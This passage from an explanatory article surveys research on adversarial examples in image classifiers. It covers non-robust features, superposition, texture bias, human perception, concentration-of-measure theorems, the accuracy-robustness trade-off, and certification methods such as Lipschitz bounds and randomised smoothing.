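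4. They trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled pictures, and tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the wrong class at random for each picture. In the other they followed a fixed rule that, for example, labelled every dog a "frog" and every frog a "horse". They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
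|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The bottom row is the most surprising, because a network that learned from the visible content of those training pictures would have learned to call dogs frogs, and would have got nearly every ordinary picture wrong. To score 43.7%, the new network must have learned to recognize frogs from the faint changes that the attack had made to pictures of dogs. Those changes could only help it recognize ordinary frogs if ordinary pictures of frogs contain something similar.

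The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts this conclusion and suggests that people may miss such patterns because human sight is less acute or because the patterns are spread across the whole picture. If the conclusion is right, an operational design domain is harder to write, because a network's reliable region may depend on faint regularities in its training pictures that nobody would think to list.

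In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features using an adversarially trained network, which should mostly ignore such features. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until the network's last internal layer responded to both in the same way, then gave the altered picture the original's label. An ordinary network trained on the altered pictures was accurate and had some resistance to attack. When the team used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. The training method was the same in both cases, so the difference in resistance came from the data.

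The idea also helps explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data would pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule, and the original attacks most often fooled the types that learned most from these pictures.

### Replies to the experiment

The journal Distill invited other researchers to check the work and published their comments in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each independently rebuilt the relabelling experiment and found that it worked, so the disagreement was about how to interpret the result.

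Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attacks had added faint traces of visible cues to the pictures. Changing a dog so that it is classified as a "frog" might make it slightly greener. To test this, Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten simple features that small changes provably cannot reverse. With the random labels, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so visible cues could account for a good part of the random-label result. With the fixed rule it got 6.81%, worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result is the one to rely on.

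Nakkiran showed that some adversarial inputs contain no useful pattern. He searched for changes that make one network give the wrong answer while ten other networks, trained on the same task, still give the right one. These attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these attacks, the new network got only 2.5% of ordinary pictures right. For 75.9% it gave the answer that the false labelling rule would give, such as "frog" for a dog, so it had learned that rule.

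The same experiment with standard attacks gave Nakkiran a less clear result than Ilyas's team had found. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the new network gave the correct answer for 23.7% of ordinary pictures and the rule's answer for 40.4%. With a different measure of distance, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. In both cases the network learned something from the faint patterns, but whether they influenced it more than the visible content did depended on the attack.

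Eric Wallace found that a network can learn to classify ordinary pictures from another network's mistakes, or from the labels another network gives to pictures from an unrelated collection. The attacks may therefore not be needed, and the network being trained may just be copying the other's habits. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered that copied habits would only help on real pictures if they were good habits, such as associating green backgrounds with frogs. Their logic seems right to me, but Wallace's results make the attacks look like one way among several of passing on what a network has learned.

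The original team also said that they had never meant to trace all adversarial inputs to useful patterns. They claimed that fixing a network's mistakes would not be enough while it still relied on patterns that an attacker can reverse. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this, since both kinds of adversarial input exist for the same network.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the faint patterns are. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt to contain only those patterns, using ordinary training and three methods that learn without labels (for example, by filling in missing parts of a picture), then added a simple classifier on top. With the least favourable method, the faint patterns gave only 31% of the accuracy that natural pictures gave, while pictures rebuilt from robust features gave 79%. They conclude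 that the faint patterns are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. However, they extracted the patterns from a network trained with labels, so a poor fit with other methods is not very surprising. They also found that networks trained on the "robust" pictures had only limited resistance to AutoAttack, which weakens the second of the 2019 experiments more than the first.

### Superposition

The next explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Many researchers think of a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold more concepts if their directions overlap a little. This packing is called superposition. If aᵢ is how active concept i is and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1, then the network's reading of concept j is

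aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all the other concepts i.

Interference is the sum of what other active concepts add to one concept's reading because they overlap with it. It stays small on ordinary pictures because few concepts are active at once. Suppose a concept overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each, and the network ignores any reading below 0.3. An ordinary picture that fully activates three of the others produces a stray reading of 0.15, which the network ignores. An attacker who activates all 100 by 0.1 produces a reading of 0.5, which is above the threshold. The linear account uses the same arithmetic, with pixels instead of overlapping concepts.

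In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using very small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so the network packs in more of them. Across 30 networks, those with more packing were generally more vulnerable, and with one type of attack the correlation was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement matters as well as the amount of packing. The effect also ran in reverse, with adversarial training reducing the packing. In one comparison, the ordinary network had twice as much interference as the robust one.

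This is good evidence of causation in the small networks, but it is imperfect because making features rarer also changes the data the networks are tested on. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should have made the effect look smaller than it is.

The evidence is weaker for real networks, because nobody can adjust superposition in a real image classifier or measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, that had received different amounts of adversarial training. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe each layer's activity using a small number of features. It did this more accurately for the more robust versions, which suggests that they have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD attacks made 2.8 times as many features active, but single-step attacks barely raised the number.

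In ResNet-18, a likely sign of superposition changed when the researchers changed the network's robustness, but this does not show that superposition makes the network vulnerable. The result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because if adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the network has fewer features left to pack.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more specific predictions. They built small networks with more classes than neurons in the middle layer, and calculated from the overlaps which change to the input should do the most damage. The changes that PGD found had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the calculated ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the layer had as many neurons as there were classes, all 1,000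 attempted attacks failed. The team also varied how strongly the inputs were correlated, which affects how networks arrange their concepts. Attacks made for one network also worked on another 5% of the time when the arrangements varied freely, and 98% when the data forced them to be nearly the same.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested larger classifiers on CIFAR-10. When they narrowed the layer before the final answer to two numbers, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers for the ten classes, the correlation fell to 0.16. Narrowing the layer to two numbers also cut ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%, so the networks that fit the theory best were too inaccurate for practical use. Overlap in earlier layers may still matter in normal networks, but they did not measure it in this experiment. They conclude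 that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

### Texture and other shortcuts

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, commenting in the Distill discussion, saw non-robust features as one case of a broader problem, which is that networks rely on superficial cues that happen to work on the training data. The best-known such cue is texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed each picture to people for 300 milliseconds and tested four standard networks on the same pictures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier.

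The preference for texture came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The same type of network, trained on these pictures, chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate on pictures with most kinds of distortion, including several kinds of noise. However, it was less accurate on blurred pictures and on ordinary ones. They did not show that a preference for shape protects against adversarial attacks.

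Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They note that the "textures" often contained recognisable parts of objects and covered the background as well as the object, so the network had more texture than shape to use. People in the original study answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have biased them towards shape. A forced choice between two cues also doesn't show how much a network depends on either one.

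Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. A basic ResNet-50 kept 80% when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28%, compared with 62% for the same network trained with modern methods and 76% for people. Shuffling also creates false edges that no training picture has, which may account for some of the loss.

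The claim that these networks mainly recognise texture therefore now looks doubtful. But the two studies agree that older networks depended on small local details much more than people do, and that a change in training can greatly reduce this. Burgert and colleagues also found that the cues differ by field, with networks for medical images relying more on colour and networks for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

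### Whether people have the same weakness

If attacks exploit real patterns in pictures, people might respond to them slightly too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blurring of the human eye, then designed changes of up to 32 brightness levels that fooled all ten at once. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and the person had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

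People made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on pictures where the same change was added upside down, though the flipped change should have degraded the picture about as much. In another test, neither of the answers offered was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered so that a network would classify it as a dog, and be asked whether it was a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's class more often than they would have by chance. With unlimited time, people could generally still see what the pictures showed.

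Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people. Attacked pictures raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. In further experiments, the researchers removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2 and 16 levels. About 390 people in each saw two altered copies of the same picture and chose which looked more like a given class. In one experiment the picture might show an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Even with changes of two levels, people chose the copy the attack was meant to favour more often than the other.

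The effect was reliable but small. At two levels, people chose as the attack predicted 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used to design the attack did so 85.3% of the time. People were answering an odd question about two nearly identical pictures, not mistaking omelettes for cats, and a faint influence was enough to tip some of their answers.

Earlier studies used more conspicuous images, such as patterns resembling television static, and produced conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and the answer options.

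The human experiments support the idea that some attacks contain real information about the target class, but they are poor evidence that people share the networks' weakness in any practical sense. The attacks had to work on several networks at once, which favours patterns that many networks have learned and excludes the single-network quirks that Nakkiran found.

### Predictions for larger and better-trained networks

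If the linear account is right, a larger network should be no safer, and larger pictures should make a network easier to fool because the attacker can change more values. Only a less linear response would help, and ordinary training does not particularly encourage one.

If non-robust features are the main cause, ordinary progress won't remove the problem. A better network would use more of the available patterns, and more data of the same kind would reinforce them. Training that penalises fragile patterns would be the remedy, though it usually lowers accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues note that accuracy doesn't have to fall, and describe an artificial task on which adversarial training finds a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

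Superposition gives a more hopeful prediction, that concepts should overlap less in a larger network because it has more room, provided that it doesn't use the room to store more concepts. Gorton and Lewis expect a lasting trade-off, because packing allows a network of a given size to do so much. The nominal size may also be misleading. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained, a layer with 384 dimensions effectively used only 29, and stronger pressure towards small weights reduced this to six.

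Cleaner labels and more data should reduce the errors that come from fitting wrong labels or too few examples. More varied training should reduce reliance on shortcuts. The gain from 28% to 62% on shuffled pictures suggests this, but shuffling is a crude distortion, not a deliberate attack.

Evidence so far is mixed on whether progress makes networks more robust. Veerabadran and colleagues cite two studies in which networks trained on more data resisted attacks better. But in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised a CIFAR-10 network's ordinary accuracy from 90.47% to 95.63% by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels into every picture, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 0.01% to zero. The attacks mostly changed the inserted pixels. These pixels had been the same in every training picture, so they carried no information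 about the class, and nothing in training had taught the network to ignore them. The network's sensitivity to them cannot have come from a useful pattern.

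## What can be proved about errors near correct inputs

Experiments cover only the networks that were trained and the attacks that were tried, so mathematicians have looked for proofs. Some theorems apply to every possible classifier, and if their assumptions hold for real pictures, engineering cannot eliminate adversarial inputs. Other proofs, called certificates, guarantee that no sufficiently small change to a particular input will alter a particular network's answer.

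### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Half of the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the other half lie on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier must decide which sphere a point lies on. The team mostly used spheres in 500 dimensions, so each point is a list of 500 numbers.

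They trained a small network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones, and it made no errors. Then they ran a version of PGD that moves a point only along its own sphere, so that the correct answer never changes. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. (Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.)

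On a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier can be wrong on very few points and still have errors close to most of the correct ones. The squares of a point's coordinates on a sphere of radius 1 add up to 1, so in 10,000 dimensions a typical coordinate is about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, in size. Suppose a classifier misclassifies only the points whose first coordinate is above 0.031. This is about 3.1 times the typical size, so only 0.1% of points exceed it. But most points have a first coordinate close to zero, so moving one by about 0.03 is enough to cause an error. Two random points are much farther apart, at about √2, or 1.41, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes.

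Mathematicians call a region cut off by a plane in this way a cap. By a classical theorem, a cap is the region of a given size that lies farthest, on average, from a random point. Any other arrangement of the errors would bring them closer. This gives Gilmer and colleagues a limit that applies to every classifier, which for large n is approximately

average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

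Here μ is the share of points that the classifier gets wrong, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations (3.09 for 0.999).

On a sphere the size of the Earth, a cap covering 0.1% of the surface has a radius of about 400 km, and the average point is about 9,600 km from its edge. On a 10,000-dimensional sphere of the same radius, the average point is about 200 km from the edge of a cap covering the same share of the surface. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in some high-dimensional spaces almost all points lie close to any region that isn't extremely small.

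Lowering the error rate moves errors only slightly farther from correct inputs. Doubling the average distance in the 10,000-dimensional example would require cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to about one in three billion. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on the 500-dimensional task, and the networks' errors were nearly as far away as the limit allows. On this task, then, no other arrangement of the errors could have put them much farther away at the same error rate.

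One of the three designs was simple enough to show how a network can be so accurate and still make errors near correct inputs. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, it computes Σ αᵢzᵢ² and classifies a point as on the inner sphere if the total is below 1. It makes no errors if all 500 of the learned numbers αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of these numbers were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was at most about one in 100 billion. A random point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so the effects of the out-of-range numbers average out. An attacker prevents this averaging by moving the point towards a few of the directions whose numbers are out of range.

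The limit allows a rule with no errors. With unlimited training data, the same design learned a perfect rule. A person could also write one by hand that checks whether a point's distance from the centre is above 1.15. This rule is correct for every point on both spheres, and moving such a point by less than 0.15 doesn't change the result.

Concentration occurs in random strings of bits as well as on spheres. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) reports that, for random strings of n bits, an attacker who can flip a number of bits proportional to √n can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. For strings of 10,000 bits, about 116 flips are enough.

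### Whether the theorems apply to real pictures

Pictures don't lie on a sphere. If each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, a picture with n values is a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem for this cube. Take any classifier, and any class to which it assigns no more than half of the cube. Then a random picture of that class is either misclassified already or within distance ε of a picture that gets a different answer, with probability at least

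1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

This formula includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). U measures the class's density at its densest point, relative to the density of pictures spread evenly over the cube.

If the pictures are spread evenly, U is 1, and a change of size ε = 1 can push at least 99.3% of them into another class, whatever the classifier. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size averages two-thirds of a brightness level per colour value, which is too small to see.

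But evenly spread pictures look like television static, and the guarantee weakens quickly when pictures are less spread out. If a class is spread evenly over only the pictures whose values all lie in the middle half of the brightness range, then U is 2 to the power 3,072 for CIFAR-10-sized pictures, which have 3,072 values. The theorem then guarantees nothing for ε below about 26, the distance covered by changing every value by almost half the brightness range. Real photographs are far more restricted, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

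Shafahi and colleagues showed that adding dimensions does not by itself make inputs easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. They proved that the best possible classifier is exactly as robust on the enlarged digits, provided the limit on the attacker's changes is scaled to match. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with about as many values per image. They attribute this more to the complexity of the pictures than to the number of dimensions. They consider the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

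Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how restricted real pictures are by fitting a box around each class of images in collections of seed photographs, food photographs, and pictures made by ten AI generators. At 32 by 32 pixels, the average seed class's box had a volume of about e^(−0.8n), where n is the number of dimensions, or sides of about 0.45. At 96 by 96 pixels, the sides were only about 0.05. For boxes this small, the theorem's guaranteed probability is below zero for changes of the size that attackers use. The boxes are rough estimates, since each seed or food class had only a few hundred original photographs and the team added altered copies to enlarge it, but the theorem's guarantee fails by a wide margin.

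Attacks nevertheless became easier as the pictures got larger. The same team trained 192 networks on versions of these pictures from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The change needed to fool the most robust network at each size on 90% of pictures, measured as the average squared change per pixel value, fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for the generated images. The theorem can't explain this trend, because its assumptions don't hold. The team leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of real pictures or the design of the networks.

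A robust classifier requires the same condition that makes the theorem fail. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its pictures in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also proved that a robust classifier does exist if each class has a small region of its own and the regions are far enough apart, though the proof doesn't show how to find it. Small regions alone aren't enough, because two classes could occupy the same one.

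Human vision is the usual evidence that real pictures meet this condition. Shafahi's theorem covers every way of dividing the cube into classes, including the labels that people would give. If it applied to photographs with a tiny ε, invisible changes to a photograph would change the label people give it, which doesn't happen. Pal and colleagues conclude that natural pictures are probably concentrated in small regions. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) also cites people as evidence that adversarial examples are not inevitable, and suggests that they occur because robust classifiers exist but take too much computation to learn.

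A weakness of this counterexample is that people might be vulnerable to changes that nobody knows how to find, because nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain. The attacks that people resist were mostly designed for networks, and the experiments described earlier found that some of them slightly affect people too. Still, people keep their answers under the particular changes that defeat networks, and a theorem about all classifiers can't explain that difference between people and networks.

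Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, estimated the limit from the pictures themselves. They looked for a set of CIFAR-10 pictures that is large enough to be a realistic set of errors but has few other pictures close to it. The set they found would leave more than 93% of pictures safe from changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, compared with about 82% for an earlier search method from *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). The most robust network on the public leaderboard scores about 75%, so concentration alone doesn't explain why it doesn't score higher.

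However, a network's errors don't have to be where they would be farthest from most inputs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) considered only error sets of pictures whose correct label is uncertain, because trained networks tend to get those wrong. This lowered the estimated limit on robustness and brought it closer to what networks achieve. Gilmer and colleagues found an even larger gap on MNIST. A hypothetical set containing 1% of the digits could be 6.59 away from a digit on average, but the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the geometry of spheres probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, which seems right given these measurements.

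### Stable under noise, unstable under attack

A different theorem, from *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), explains why random testing can miss the problem completely. It concerns two classes, each filling a solid ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The centres are 2ε apart, so the balls overlap almost entirely when ε is small. The classifier splits the space with a flat boundary halfway between the centres.

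In two or three dimensions this classifier would be close to useless. In high dimensions it is excellent, because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the slice through its centre that runs parallel to the boundary. Most points are therefore about ε from the boundary, on the correct side. Suppose that n is 10,000, ε is 0.05, and the points are spread evenly through each ball. The theorems then give three results:

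- The classifier gets at most about two points in a million wrong.
- For all but about two points in a million, there is a change of length 0.1 that produces a wrong answer.
- A random change of length up to 0.1 produces a wrong answer at most once in about 31,000 attempts.

A random change spreads its length over 10,000 directions, and only one of them leads to the boundary. The earlier arithmetic on aligned and random pixel changes covered one classifier and one picture, but Sutton and colleagues prove that both properties hold for almost all inputs at once. They extend the proof, within limits, to curved boundaries and less evenly spread data.

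They also checked the effect on real photographs by training a small network to tell apart the two classes in each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For most pairs, a simple gradient attack could change the answer on more than 80% of the pictures the network had classified correctly. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these vulnerable pictures, all five times as large as the successful attack. For most pairs, fewer than 5% of the vulnerable pictures were misclassified even once.

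The gap between the data and the boundary affects whether random tests reveal these errors. When the team removed the gap from a similar model, random changes produced errors fairly often, in high dimensions as well as low ones, so a tester would have noticed the problem. With even a small gap, random tests can miss errors that an attacker can still find. A network that passes a noise test may therefore be more misleading than one that fails it.

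### The claimed trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, by about eight percentage points in Bunzel's matched comparison. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue that this loss may be unavoidable, and prove that it is for an artificial task with two classes.

Suppose a program has to tell cats from dogs using 10,000 weak clues and one strong one. Each weak clue averages +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue is barely better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. The strong clue is either +1, indicating a cat, or −1, indicating a dog, and is right 95% of the time.

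An attacker who may change every value by 0.06 can make a cat's faint clues look exactly like a dog's, but barely affects the bold clue. The attacked cat usually has a cat's bold clue and a dog's faint clues. The 5% of unattacked dogs whose bold clue is wrong have the same combination. No classifier can tell these dogs from those cats, so one that classifies the dogs correctly must misclassify the cats.

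A classifier with error rate δ on ordinary animals can therefore have an accuracy of at most 19δ on attacked ones (19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05). If it is 99% accurate on ordinary animals, it gets at most 19% of attacked ones right. A classifier that uses only the bold clue scores 95% on both. More data or a larger network can't raise the limit, because it applies even to the best possible classifier.

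The proof depends on the bold clue being wrong fairly often. If it were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. So the dispute is about whether real classes have a clue that is both reliable and hard to alter. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports Yang and colleagues' view that the trade-off may come from current training methods rather than the task. Pal's theorem supports this view for any well-separated classes. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* treated the question as open.

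Photographs that people label easily probably contain a reliable clue, since people must be using something. An unavoidable trade-off is therefore unlikely for these photographs, but it may exist for tasks such as reading faint signs of disease in a scan, where no single feature is reliable. The measured loss of eight points doesn't show whether the trade-off is unavoidable, because either a real limit or poor training methods would produce a loss.

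### Checking one network exactly

Someone who wants to use a particular network may need only a certificate for its answer to a particular picture, not a result that holds for all classifiers. A certificate is a proof that no small change to the picture alters the answer. A program that searches for such a proof is called a verifier, and it is complete if it always either proves the answer stable or finds a small change that alters it.

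Many networks are built from simple units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If a verifier knows which units are passing on their inputs, it can treat the network as linear, which makes it easy to analyse. But small changes to the picture can switch units on and off. If 300 units could each be on or off, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A good verifier can rule out many of these at once, but in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete (recounted in *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). No known method for solving NP-complete problems stays fast in the worst case as the problems grow.

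Verifiers for larger networks therefore take shortcuts that sometimes leave them without an answer. Take a tiny network with one input x, which can vary between −1 and 1, and the score

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The network keeps its answer as long as the score is positive. A complete verifier considers positive and negative x separately, finds that the score is never below 0.5, and proves that the answer is stable. A verifier that does less computation uses only the fact that each ReLU's output is between 0 and 1. It has to allow for both outputs being 1 at the same time, which would give a score of −0.5. That can't happen, since x can't be both positive and negative, but this verifier can't rule it out and returns "unknown". In a deep network, this imprecision builds up from layer to layer.

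### Networks that cannot change quickly

Another approach is to build networks that are easy to certify. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L·d. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. If L is known, the answer can't change within a distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

The factor of √2 appears because an attacker can lower the highest score and raise the second highest at the same time. This certificate takes almost no extra computation, since the network already produces the scores.

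Finding a value of L small enough to be useful is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid value, but it is usually far too large. For example, 50 layers that each stretch distances by up to 1.5 times give a combined constant of about 640 million. Designers instead restrict each layer so that it can't increase distances, which keeps L at 1 however many layers there are. Some add a penalty during training, which enforces the restriction only approximately. Others compute each layer's weights with a formula that can produce only permitted values, or adjust the training steps so that the weights never leave the permitted set.

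Training also has to push the scores apart, or the certificates will be correct but cover only tiny changes. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. In the ordinary network, the decision boundary was only about 0.07 away, even though the winning score led by 10.2. The other network, which had a Lipschitz constant of 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24, equivalent to changing every pixel value by roughly one brightness level.

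The usual measure of progress is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and can certify at a chosen radius. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which can only understate it, and accuracy measured by testing with attacks, which can only overstate it. Brau and colleagues (October 2026) describe steady gains in certified accuracy, largely from data. Adding artificially generated pictures has raised it by up to 8%. Prach and Lampert found in 2025 that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5%. LipNeXt, a 2026 design, extended the approach to networks with a billion adjustable numbers.

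These methods don't carry over easily to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so there is no limit to how fast the output can change. Researchers have built modified attention layers that have a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of older image networks. The top networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard got their scores through adversarial training, which provides no certificates.

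### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing produces certificates for any classifier, including one whose workings are unknown. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common answer becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier. If the noise on each pixel value has standard deviation σ, and the top two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B among the noisy copies, the smoothed answer can't change within a distance of

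R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Cohen and colleagues derived this radius in 2019. The guarantee holds because moving the picture slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the votes can't change much. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that vote for the top class from the rest, and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. If the top class has 99% of the votes, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the attacker has to move the picture that far to tie the vote.

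With σ = 0.5, p_A at least 0.99 and p_B therefore at most 0.01, the radius is

(0.5/2) × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 values alters each one by 0.003, about three-quarters of one brightness level. The noise has a standard deviation of 127 levels. The classifier has to recognise pictures through very heavy noise to guarantee its answer against a change that nobody could see.

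The program has to estimate the true probabilities by sampling. To establish with 99.9% confidence that the top class has a probability of at least 0.99, it needs 688 noisy copies, even if every one gets the same answer. More copies increase the radius slowly. With 10,000 unanimous copies the radius would be about 1.60, and with 100,000 it would be about 1.90. Each copy requires a full run of the network, which is a serious obstacle for a car that has to read a sign in a fraction of a second. The guarantee is also statistical and has a small chance of being wrong, whereas a Lipschitz certificate is meant to be certain.

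A Lipschitz certificate is reliable only if the program that computes it is correct. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. One standard method of computing a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in a published certification program. The program certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a distance of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

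### What a certificate leaves out

A certified distance of 1.16 is easier to judge next to some ordinary changes to a picture of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Change to the picture | Distance |
|---|---|
| Every value changes by one brightness level | 1.5 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.7 |
| Every value changes by four levels, the ImageNet leaderboard's budget | 6.1 |
| A white square, 100 pixels wide on a black background, moves sideways by one pixel | 24.5 |

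The certificate covers none of these changes. The network may still classify the changed pictures correctly, but there is no proof that it will. People would hardly notice the square's movement, but it changes 600 values by the full brightness range, because one edge turns black and the other white. Rotating a sign by a few degrees has the same effect along all its edges. Rain covers parts of the picture with streaks and drops, and a single bright drop can exceed the certified distance.

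A larger radius wouldn't make certificates useful for natural changes such as rain. A certificate covers every change up to a given distance, and a picture with rain on it may be farther from the original than a picture in which the sign has been replaced with a different one. No classifier should give the same answer throughout a region that includes both pictures. Certificates for natural changes therefore need another measure of what counts as small. Brau and colleagues report that Abad Rocamora and colleagues devised one for text in 2025, which counts the edits an attacker makes. For rain, somebody would first have to describe mathematically everything that rain can do to a picture.

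A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a road-sign classifier is shown a sign that fits none of its classes, it will still pick one, and it may certify that choice at a large radius. Detecting such signs is a separate problem with its own impossibility theorems.

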